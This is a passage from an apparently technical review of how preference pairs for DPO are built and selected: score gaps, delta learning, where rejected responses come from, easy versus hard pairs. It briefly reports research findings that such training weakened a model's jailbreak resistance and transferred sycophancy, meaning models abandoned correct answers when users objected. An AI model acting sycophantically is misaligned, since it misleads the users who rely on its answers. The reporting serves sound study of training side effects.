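|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 75.1% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 75.5% |
| 3 or more | 83.2% | 76.5% |

Both benchmarks test whether a model follows instructions over several turns of conversation. Huang, Lin and colleagues write that models trained on pairs with larger gaps consistently did better. A gap of 1 gave the worst results throughout, but on SysBench the other two groups were practically tied, and a gap of 2 did slightly better on the two stricter measures.

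Their explanation is plausible, because an LLM judge decided whether each response met each constraint. Suppose that each difference the judge finds has an independent 10% chance of being a mistake. The chance that the label rests only on mistakes is then 10% for a gap of 1, 1% for a gap of 2 and 0.1% for a gap of 3, so most of the benefit should come from raising the gap from 1 to 2. The SysBench results fit this prediction, but on Multi-IF the bigger improvement came from raising the gap beyond 2.

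Judge error cannot be the whole explanation, because small gaps also give poor results when code checks the responses. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) generated 48,000 instructions from 23 constraints that a program can verify, such as using exactly seven parentheses or ending with a one-sentence summary. They sampled 64 responses to each instruction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then built training sets of equal size in which the chosen and rejected responses satisfied fixed numbers of constraints.

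They tested the trained models on IFEval, a public benchmark with a different set of verifiable constraints. The score is the percentage of responses that satisfy every constraint, and the model started at 71.7%. With four constraints per training instruction, the results were:

| Constraints met by the chosen response | Constraints met by the rejected response | Gap | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
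| 4 | 1 | 3 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 77.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 74.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 79.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 78.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 74.6% |

The score depends on the gap between the two responses and hardly at all on whether the chosen one meets three constraints or four. In the third row, the chosen response meets every constraint and the rejected one breaks only one. The label is correct and the rejected response isn't better on any constraint, but this dataset was the least effective of the six.

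A likely reason is that two independently written responses also differ in many ways unrelated to the constraints. A single constraint is then only a small part of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, while three constraints make up a larger share.

Some of the paper's other results support this. Kim and colleagues also built pairs with a search method that gives both responses the same opening, which removes some of the irrelevant differences. Shrinking the gap from 3 to 1 lowered IFEval scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points with independent responses and by 2.5 to 3.8 points with shared openings. In each of the four matched comparisons, the drop was 1.2 to 1.4 points smaller with shared openings.

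Kim and colleagues also tested mixtures and concluded that combining wide and narrow gaps often works best, but the evidence for this is weak. With four constraints per instruction, the IFEval score was 78.5% with gaps of 3 alone, 79.8% with gaps of 2 and 3, and 80.0% with gaps of 1, 2 and 3. With five constraints, the corresponding scores were 78.9%, 78.5% and 78.5%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs of a single recipe, which scored 79.0%, 79.7% and 80.1% in three of the paper's comparisons, possibly with different amounts of data. The results do suggest that replacing some wide-gap pairs with narrow-gap ones does little harm.

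This doesn't mean trivial pairs are useful. The rejected responses came from a competent chat model, and a response that breaks three formatting rules may still be fluent and on topic. A gap of three constraints is large for this experiment but much smaller than the gap between an essay and garbled text.

### What else changes with the gap

A gap can widen because the chosen response gets better, the rejected one gets worse, or both. The 400-sample results from Xiao and colleagues allow a rough comparison of pairs with similar gaps but different quality, and in these comparisons raising the scores of both responses never helped. At gaps of about 1, 2, 3 and 4 SDs, models trained with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one did 6.7, 4.5, 0.2 and 2.4 points worse than those trained with a chosen response 2 SDs above the mean.

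He and colleagues found the opposite, a large benefit from higher scores, and Kim and colleagues found almost no effect. All three results could be correct if the chosen response mainly has to be at least as good as what the model already writes. The chosen responses in He and colleagues' low-scoring pairs were probably worse than that. On test instructions with four constraints, Kim and colleagues' untrained model satisfied an average of about 2.9 (72%), so a chosen response that satisfied three was no worse than usual. Both chosen responses in Xiao and colleagues' comparison were far above the model's average.

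The highest-scoring of 400 responses may also rank first partly because the reward model overrated it, in which case the real quality gap is smaller than the score gap. This would matter most in the closest pairs, where the highest-scoring response was at the greatest disadvantage.

Filtering by gap can also change which models the responses come from. In the pool of models that He and colleagues used, most had average scores between 6 and 7, but Phi-3-mini averaged only 3.59. Pairs with a gap of 4 or more probably include many rejected responses from such weak models. A model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid the weak models' habits instead of learning what makes an answer good. Xiao and colleagues didn't have this problem because each model wrote both responses in its own pairs, which may be why large gaps worked for them.

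The effect of length is harder to assess. In He and colleagues' data, response length was not strongly related to the judge's score, so length alone probably does not explain their results. Xiao and colleagues found that using the lowest-scoring response reduced both the ordinary and the length-controlled win rate, so the trained model's verbosity is an unlikely cause. However, the lowest-scoring responses could still have been unusually long or short. Tsai and colleagues caution that the number and mix of their pairs changed along with the minimum gap, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the gap either.

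The two experiments also measure the gap in different units, points and standard deviations (SDs), and converting points to SDs does not make them comparable. He and colleagues treat a score variance of 3 as the lower limit of "high". At that variance, the SD is about 1.7 points, so a gap of 4 points is about 2.3 SDs, less than the 4 SDs that worked best for Xiao and colleagues. The SD of 1.7 points describes variation among several models, while the SD that Xiao and colleagues use describes variation within one.

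A rule such as "use a gap of 2 or 3" therefore has no clear meaning for another scorer or another set of responses. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a margin in the training loss, whose best value depended on how widely the score gaps were spread in each dataset. A setting that was too strict led to repetitive text on a dataset with small gaps, and one that was too loose weakened the results on a dataset with large gaps.

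## Where should the rejected response come from?

Two pairs with the same score gap can teach a model different things, because a response can be worse in many ways. The source of the rejected response largely determines how it is worse than the chosen one.

If the model in training writes both responses, they tend to share its style and vocabulary. The low-scored response then differs mainly in mistakes the model makes, which are worth correcting, and in anything the scorer is biased against. A response drawn at random from the same samples also reflects the model's own style and mistakes, and is less likely to be a broken outlier, but the gap in quality is usually smaller and the label less certain. A weaker model's response is more reliably worse, but it also differs in habits such as length and formatting, which may have little to do with quality. A damaged copy of the chosen response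 differs only in the damage, so the pair clearly teaches the model to avoid that flaw but teaches little else.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of writing a program that returns the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number but never goes below zero, so it fails only when every number is negative. Pairing the correct program with the first wrong one teaches the model to prefer the maximum to the minimum. The second wrong program also takes the maximum, so pairing it with the correct one teaches the model only to drop the zero limit. A model that already interprets "largest" correctly would gain little from the first pair, even though the error is bigger.

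### Learning from a stronger and a weaker model

The best argument for large, reliable differences comes from *delta learning*. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. In their recipe, one model writes every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, so no scorer is needed.

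They trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the model that He and colleagues also started from, and averaged 11 benchmarks. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The Tülu 3 data relied on responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. The 3B Qwen model itself scored only 57.5, about the same as the student, and the 1.5B model scored 45.8.

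Model size is only a rough guide to which response is better. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs in the best dataset. Switching to GPT-4o's labels lowered the score from 63.4 to 62.9, so the disputed labels did no visible harm.

A model trained on preference pairs can go far beyond the examples in them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After it was trained to imitate responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs favored more headings but set no upper limit. Going beyond the examples in this way is useful when the goal is accuracy, but harmful when it is a matter of style.

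Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the ideal vector. Preferring the labels of a better teacher θ_c to those of a worse teacher θ_r moves the student, on average, in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The better teacher lies closer to the ideal, so the difference between the two teachers points partly towards the ideal, even if both are poor. It also contains the teachers' errors, which do harm when they point in a similar direction to the student's. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other, the proof's condition for improvement fails only when the cosine between their combined errors and the student's exceeds about 0.16.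 Two random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so random errors are nearly harmless. But real language models learn from similar data, so their errors may not be random.

To vary the gap, Geng and colleagues trained the student on a separate dataset for each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. Performance rose until the average gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's scale of 1 to 5, then levelled off. It did not fall at the widest gaps, although it had in He and colleagues' experiments. But these gaps are averages over whole datasets, and a dataset with an average of 0.55 can contain trivial, close and reversed pairs. Two datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model, and the rejected ones came from the 32B or 14B model. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses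 in these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

The six-point gain may also depend on the student, which had not yet been through preference training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, gained only 0.4 points from learning to prefer its own responses to a smaller model's. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports average gains across pairs of source models of 0.55 points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and 0.14 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

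The Allen Institute for AI has nonetheless adopted delta learning for Olmo 3, its family of open models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), training their reasoning model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made the model worse. The developers got a useful signal from the same Qwen3 32B responses by pairing them with responses that were as poor as possible.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe the mixture of preference data for the 7B chat model in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 selected the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

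### Using the student's own mistakes

Cai and colleagues found that smaller models were a better source of rejected responses than the student's own failures. Their students, Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 72B, first learned to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, then went through DPO on 24,248 new problems. GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, and every rejected response failed at least one automatic test, so there was little doubt about the labels.

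The table gives the average success rate over four sampled solutions to each of 5,000 new problems:

| Student | Before DPO | More imitation instead of DPO | DPO, student's own failures | DPO, best smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.2% | 60.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 62.9% | 64.5% | 63.1% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 67.5% |

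Failures from a smaller Qwen model worked better than the student's own failures in all 18 combinations of student and smaller model, so the last column does not depend on a lucky choice. In a separate test with the 14B student, Cai and colleagues gradually replaced failures from the original 14B model with failures from a 1B Llama model, and the success rate rose steadily from 59.7% to 63.3%.

The advantage is much smaller when the model always picks its most probable token instead of sampling. For the 14B student it falls from 4.4 points to 1.0, and for the 72B student from 2.4 to 0.3. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the model giving its best answer more consistently.

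Cai and colleagues attribute part of the effect to how likely the rejected response is under the reference model. The 14B reference model gave its own failures a typical probability of 0.92 per token, compared with 0.68 for failures from the 0.5B model. A wrong program that the reference model was very likely to write may share most of its code with a correct one, leaving little useful contrast. Across sources, higher likelihood correlated with lower success (−0.75 to −0.97), although each correlation rests on only five to eight sources.

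A controlled test supports this explanation but suggests the effect is small. For each problem, Cai and colleagues sampled eight responses from one source and selected a likely, an unlikely and a random one. They kept only problems where the three selected responses passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With the 1.5B model as the source, unlikely responses gave 63.1% and likely ones 61.9%. For the other four sources, the difference was 0.5 to 0.6 points.

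Likelihood cannot explain most of the gap between sources. Unlikely failures from the original 14B model gave 59.9%, while likely failures from the 7B model gave 61.5%, even though the 7B model's failures were much more likely under the reference model.

### Can the student learn to recognise the source?

He and colleagues also found that the student's own responses can be a poor choice for the rejected side. Their best datasets paired a response from the student with one from another model, and either could be the better one. This mixture beat pairs written entirely by other models by 1.38 points and pairs written entirely by the student by 2.56. They then fixed which side the student's responses were on:

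| Student's responses | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Chosen or rejected | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| Always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| Always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.88 |

The average in the last result was only 1 point lower than the untrained model's, because of a drop on LiveBench, though He and colleagues call the result catastrophic. The main failure was that scores elsewhere did not improve.

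They suggest two causes. When the student writes every response on one side, its habits reveal the label, and training can reward telling responses apart by those habits instead of by quality. When the student's responses are always the rejected ones, DPO also keeps lowering the probability of text that the student would normally write. The experiment does not separate these causes from the effect of the score gap, because the fixed datasets paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones.

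A perfect match between source and label is not enough to ruin training. In delta learning, one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, yet the method improved the same student by six points. The second cause fits the evidence better. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, training the student to prefer GPT-4o's solutions to its own failures did worse than plain imitation at three of the four sizes. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to prefer human solutions to its own on school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The trained model wrote strings of digits and nonsensical calculations.

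Pairs from two fixed models can still teach a shortcut if the models have different styles. Huang and Goyal always labelled Gemma-2-9B's response as chosen and Mistral-7B's as rejected. After training on these pairs, Llama-2-7B-Chat used more emojis and bold text, and its ordinary AlpacaEval win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. When a reward model labelled the same pairs instead, the win rate rose to 11.5%. About 70% of the chosen responses still came from Gemma, but the source no longer determined the label. Geng and colleagues built each pair from two models in the same family, which may have limited such differences in style.

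Models from the same family can also pass on less visible traits. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after. Training only on pairs with Qwen3-32B's response chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's raised it to 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Across 15 pairs of source models, the log ratio of their rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained students. The pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from many models had less than half the effect of the full dataset.

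Almost none of the training conversations contained a user objecting to a correct answer, and the chosen responses were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible did not help. The student apparently learned a difference between the two models that was spread thinly over the whole dataset, so inspecting individual pairs would not have revealed the problem.

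Geng and colleagues found a similar side effect. Training on their best dataset reduced the student's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. One reason may be that the 3B Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. That cannot be the only reason, because the Llama pairs also reduced the score, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one.

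### Measuring how much of the difference is useful

Huang and Goyal's *distance-calibrated reward margin*, or DCRM, compares the score gap with the total difference between two responses:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here r_Δ is the score gap, e_Δ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator, which cannot exceed 0.5, represents the difference worth learning, and the denominator represents all differences, including irrelevant ones.

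With invented distances, the planet essay from the Mercury example gives these values:

| Planet essay compared with | Score gap | e_Δ | p_Δ | DCRM × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with two false claims | 1.0 | 10 | 9 | 11.6 |
| The metal essay | 0.2 | 400 | 19 | 0.12 |
| Garbled text | 6.0 | 400 | 599 | 0.50 |

The damaged copy scores 23 times as high as the garbled text, despite a much smaller gap.

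Across the models that Huang and Goyal trained, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. DCRM's correlation with gains was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench. When they selected pairs from each student's existing responses, using DCRM instead of the widest score gap raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 22.8% to 24.8%, but that of Llama-2-7B-Chat only from 22.36% to 22.41%. Choosing the two most similar responses regardless of their scores gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 14.8%, so similarity is not enough without a difference in quality.

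The best source for the rejected response depends on where the chosen one came from. Llama-2-7B-Chat did best when it wrote both, which seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' advice to use a smaller model. But if a stronger model writes the chosen response, the student's usual style appears only on the rejected side, and DPO is more likely to suppress it than if the student had written both.

### Rejected responses that are obviously wrong

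Cai and colleagues also tested trivial pairs directly. They replaced the smaller model's failed programs with gibberish of the same length. In another version they kept the real programs but assigned them to the wrong problems, and in a third they also shuffled the code tokens:

| Rejected response | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (more imitation) | 56.3% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
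| Gibberish | 57.4% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.2% |
| Shuffled code from another problem | 57.9% | 61.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Program from another problem | 58.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 66.4% |
| Failed program for the same problem | 58.5% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Gibberish rejected responses barely helped any student except the smallest, even though their labels were certain and DPO lowered their probability the most. They also did no harm here, perhaps because the chosen solutions were good enough to learn from on their own.

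Programs written for a different problem are also obviously wrong, but using them as rejected responses gave about half or more of the benefit that real failures had over gibberish. These pairs could not show the student how to fix an error in the given problem, so it must have been learning something general about weak code. This resembles the shortcut that He and colleagues warn about, but here it improved the results.

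A pair is trivial when the student already gets right everything that differs between the two responses. This can be true even if the responses are nearly identical, for example when the rejected response is a copy of the chosen one with a single error that the student never makes.

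## Why do studies disagree about easy and hard pairs?

Developers often select pairs from an existing dataset instead of building new ones. Papers on selection usually call a pair easy if the gap between its responses is large and hard if the gap is small. Most recommend the easy pairs, which seems to conflict with the finding that trivial pairs teach little. One instead recommends training on the hardest tenth. Papers on both sides report that a small subset can match or beat the full dataset.

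### The case for easy pairs

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assume a perfect reward model so that scoring errors cannot distort the comparison. Easier pairs, those with a larger reward gap between the two responses, consistently worked better for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. The advantage was greatest for small models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy.

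The same pattern appears with human labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to measure the score gap in every pair, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then used each reward model to train a language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language model's answers with the chosen responses in the test data:

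| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The last two columns show the best result among several subset sizes, which makes both methods look better than they are. The best large-gap subsets contained 40% to 60% of the data. With DPO, the same kind of filter raised Llama-2-7B from 66.8% to 73.6%.

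They argue that a single label exaggerates a close preference much more than a clear one. Oddly, the filtered reward models ranked test pairs about as accurately as the others and differed only in being more confident. The better language models may have benefited from larger differences in reward rather than more accurate rankings.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by a model's loss on each pair, without an external scorer. They trained a model with DPO on half of the dataset and computed its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this with different splits and called the pairs with the highest average loss difficult. Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral-7B model from 15.1% to 27.1%, and that of a Llama-3-8B model from 18.2% to 24.9%. Most of the benefit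 came from leaving out the difficult pairs, and presenting the rest in order of difficulty added little.

Other researchers have had less success with this method, called Selective DPO. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a Llama-3-8B model in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*. The ordinary win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled win rate fell slightly, which fits Gao and colleagues' own warning that the method favours longer responses. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and responses from that model, Selective DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for standard DPO.

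The most detailed comparison is by Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*. They kept each dataset's labels but measured the gaps again, once with a reward model and once with the implicit margin of a small DPO-trained model. A gap could therefore be negative, meaning that the new measurement favoured the response labelled as worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs at a time, and GPT-4 judged the results:

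| Pairs selected | TL;DR (summaries) | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest score gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Score gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative score gap | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
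| Both measures combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with a gap near zero did 3 to 10 points worse than random pairs, and pairs with a strongly negative gap did 14 to 57 points worse. A study that counts both as "hard" may therefore mostly measure the damage from the strongly negative pairs. Easy pairs can also do worse than random ones, as those with the largest implicit margins did on TL;DR.

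The combined method, BeeS, converts each gap into a rough probability that the label is right, then multiplies the probabilities and rescales the result. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 0.93, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5. A pair therefore ranks high only if neither probability is very low. Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% when trained on the 10% of UltraFeedback that BeeS selected, compared with 17.3% when trained on the full dataset.

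### The case for hard pairs

Qi and colleagues selected the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins according to a finished Llama-3 model, and used them to train Tulu-3-8B-SFT with DPO. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
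| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the hard pairs beat training on random ones on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. That is less than the standard error of up to 1.9 points that Tsai and colleagues report for one evaluation on this benchmark, though the consistency across datasets is some evidence of a real effect. When the researchers trained reward models instead, the advantage over random selection was 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench. But on Skywork, training on the hard pairs gave only 61% accuracy on the reasoning questions, compared with 84% after training on all pairs.

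Their method also selects some pairs that their theory excludes. They argue for choosing pairs with margins near zero and treat negative margins as undesirable, because these suggest a reversed preference. But they rank pairs by signed value, so the most negative margins come first. Selecting the pairs with margins closest to zero would have tested the theory more directly.

Qi and colleagues used Selective DPO as a baseline, and it did worse than random selection on UltraFeedback. This is weak evidence against easy pairs because they kept only 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept 50% and found that very small selections worked poorly. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as including a measure of reward-model uncertainty, which the original does not use.

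### Different measures of the gap

The studies may disagree partly because some use the score gap and others use the implicit margin. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two on UltraFeedback. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that the score gaps of easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. A pair with a small implicit margin can therefore have a large score gap, so the recommendations of Lin and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues might both be correct.

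This doesn't explain why Gao and Qi disagree, because both rely on the implicit margin. The pairs with the highest DPO loss, which Gao and colleagues call difficult, also have the most negative margins. If the same model computed the margins for both methods, one would discard pairs that the other would keep.

But the two studies used different models to compute their measures. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss meant a label did not fit the patterns in the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used an existing model trained elsewhere. Replacing it with either of two other existing models changed RewardBench accuracy by about one point or less. Qi and colleagues did not try a model trained on the dataset itself.

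The size of the subset may also matter. The 2,000 pairs that were so harmful in Deng and colleagues' experiments were only a few percent of each dataset, while a 10% selection probably includes many pairs with less extreme margins. When Qi and colleagues reduced their SHP selection to the hardest 5%, RewardBench accuracy fell from 70.6% to 62.8%. Lack of data is an unlikely cause, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and their 10% selections from the other datasets were smaller yet gave accuracies of 73% to 76%. The pairs with the most negative margins were probably harmful here too.

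### Wrong labels

Pairs with small score gaps often have doubtful labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the dataset's labels 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest. The hardest pairs in Gao and colleagues' data include some with obviously wrong labels. In one, the instruction is to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response just punctuates it, while the chosen one adds a long description of the coast.

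Gao and colleagues nonetheless argue that wrong labels are not the main problem. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, and the model did no better. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but many still could have been. For example, if half were wrong, reversing them all would correct that half and make the other half wrong.

Label noise cannot be the whole explanation. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs trained better models even with a perfect reward model, where the response with the higher score really is better. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with constraints that a program can check, pairs with small gaps also did worse even when the labels were right.

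Assuming a perfect reward model also means assuming that every pair has a correct ranking, which rules out ambiguous instructions such as "Tell me about Mercury".

### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Another explanation, from Gao and colleagues, is that some correct preferences are beyond a model's abilities. Among pairs of medium difficulty, they found correct labels on tasks such as adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one and translating Japanese into Filipino. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of a dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. Performance peaked at about 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

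Two other studies fit this pattern. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs helped small models most. Deng and colleagues used BeeS to select 10% of the data. Compared with using all the data, this raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by 6.5 points, but that of the 14B version by only 0.2 points.

Results from Qi and colleagues, however, suggest that small models can use hard pairs. A 2B reward model trained on the hardest tenth of each dataset beat the same model trained on random pairs in all four comparisons. Deng and colleagues also found that training loss fell as quickly on pairs with very negative gaps as on pairs with very large ones. The model easily learned the preferences in the negative-gap pairs, but they made its answers worse. Larger models may instead tolerate bad labels better, which would produce the same pattern across model sizes.

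Whether hard pairs do harm also depends on the test, because discarding them can improve chat while removing examples needed for other tasks. The Mistral model scored 14.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K after Selective DPO on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, and 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Adding the next 10% of pairs raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of difficult mathematics examples and partly to correct answers in the wrong format.

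### When both responses become less likely

Pang and colleagues suggest that training on hard pairs works badly because DPO can lower the probability of both responses, which is called *likelihood displacement*. They cite several papers from 2024, including *Unintentional Unalignment* by Razin and colleagues. To address this effect, Razin and colleagues score pairs and filter out the difficult ones.

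The effect can occur because DPO rewards only how much more likely the chosen response becomes relative to the rejected one. Suppose a model writes replies with two, three or six headings, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and is trained on a pair in which the reply with three headings is chosen over the reply with two. If the model can only adjust its general tendency to use headings, a small update might add 0.1 per heading to the score that determines each reply's probability. The new probabilities are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.38. The chosen reply is now more likely than the rejected one, but both are less likely than before, and only the reply with six headings, which is not in the pair, has become more likely.

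If the chosen reply had six headings and the rejected one had two, the same update would have made the chosen reply more likely. In this example, the problem is worse for similar responses because another possible response lies further in the rewarded direction.

Pang and colleagues' remedy, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the easier pairs, then trains the model to imitate the chosen response in roughly the hardest tenth. On UltraFeedback, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4%, but lowered its Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. Using imitation for about half of the pairs reduced the length-controlled rate to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. Imitation may help in small amounts, but it also teaches the model to copy weaknesses in the chosen responses.

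Likelihood displacement cannot explain why easy pairs also produce better reward models, because reward models score responses and do not generate them. A small score gap also does not mean the texts are similar. The planet and metal essays have nearly equal scores but share few sentences. When Kim and colleagues gave both responses the same opening, which made them more alike, small gaps did less harm. Displacement may be a serious problem for some pairs, but it is unlikely to explain why easy pairs generally work better.

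### Selecting pairs and building them

Selecting pairs with large gaps from an existing dataset usually removes some instructions, whereas someone who builds such pairs can keep the same instructions and change the responses, as Xiao and colleagues did. Deng and colleagues say that pairs with small gaps often come with poor instructions, and *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on the quarter of instructions with the lowest average scores produced worse models. Some of the benefit of easy pairs may therefore come from better instructions.

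The largest gaps in an ordinary dataset may also be moderate compared with those in deliberately built pairs. About half of the UltraFeedback pairs that Pang and colleagues examined had ratings less than one point apart. Choosing the easiest pairs there mainly excludes pairs with similar ratings, while pairing the best and worst of 400 responses can select broken outliers.

If this were the full explanation, selecting pairs with large gaps should stop helping once every pair already consists of a best and a worst response. Deng and colleagues tested a dataset of such pairs, each taken from five responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Many of the preferences were still unclear when scored by a second reward model. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps under that reward model gave a length-controlled win rate of 35.1%, compared with 31.5% for random pairs and 32.3%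 for all pairs. Selecting large gaps therefore still helped, although five samples rarely produce the extremes that caused problems with hundreds.

One supposedly hard selection did almost as well, reaching 35.0%. It used pairs whose responses had similar scores for how closely they relate to the instruction. But these scores are a weak indicator of quality, and all the pairs had already passed through the best-versus-worst selection, so they may have combined similar content with a clear difference in quality.

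Easy pairs should also lose their value sooner when β is higher. Once the log-probability shifts of the two responses differ by 40 during training, the pair's weight is 0.02 with β = 0.1 but 0.40 with β = 0.01. Deng and colleagues used β = 0.01 when they matched the results of the full dataset with 3,000 selected pairs, one-twentieth of the data. Gao and colleagues also used 0.01.

### Combining the score gap and the implicit margin

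Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called *alignment potential*. It favours pairs that a reward model finds clearly different but the language model does not yet distinguish:

$$M_{\text{AP}}=\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big|-\big|\beta s(y_w)-\beta s(y_l)\big|$$

The first term is the score gap, and the second is the size of the implicit margin. In the table below, the first three pairs use the Mercury scores with invented implicit margins. The fourth is the real case in which the reward model gave a wrong answer the higher score.

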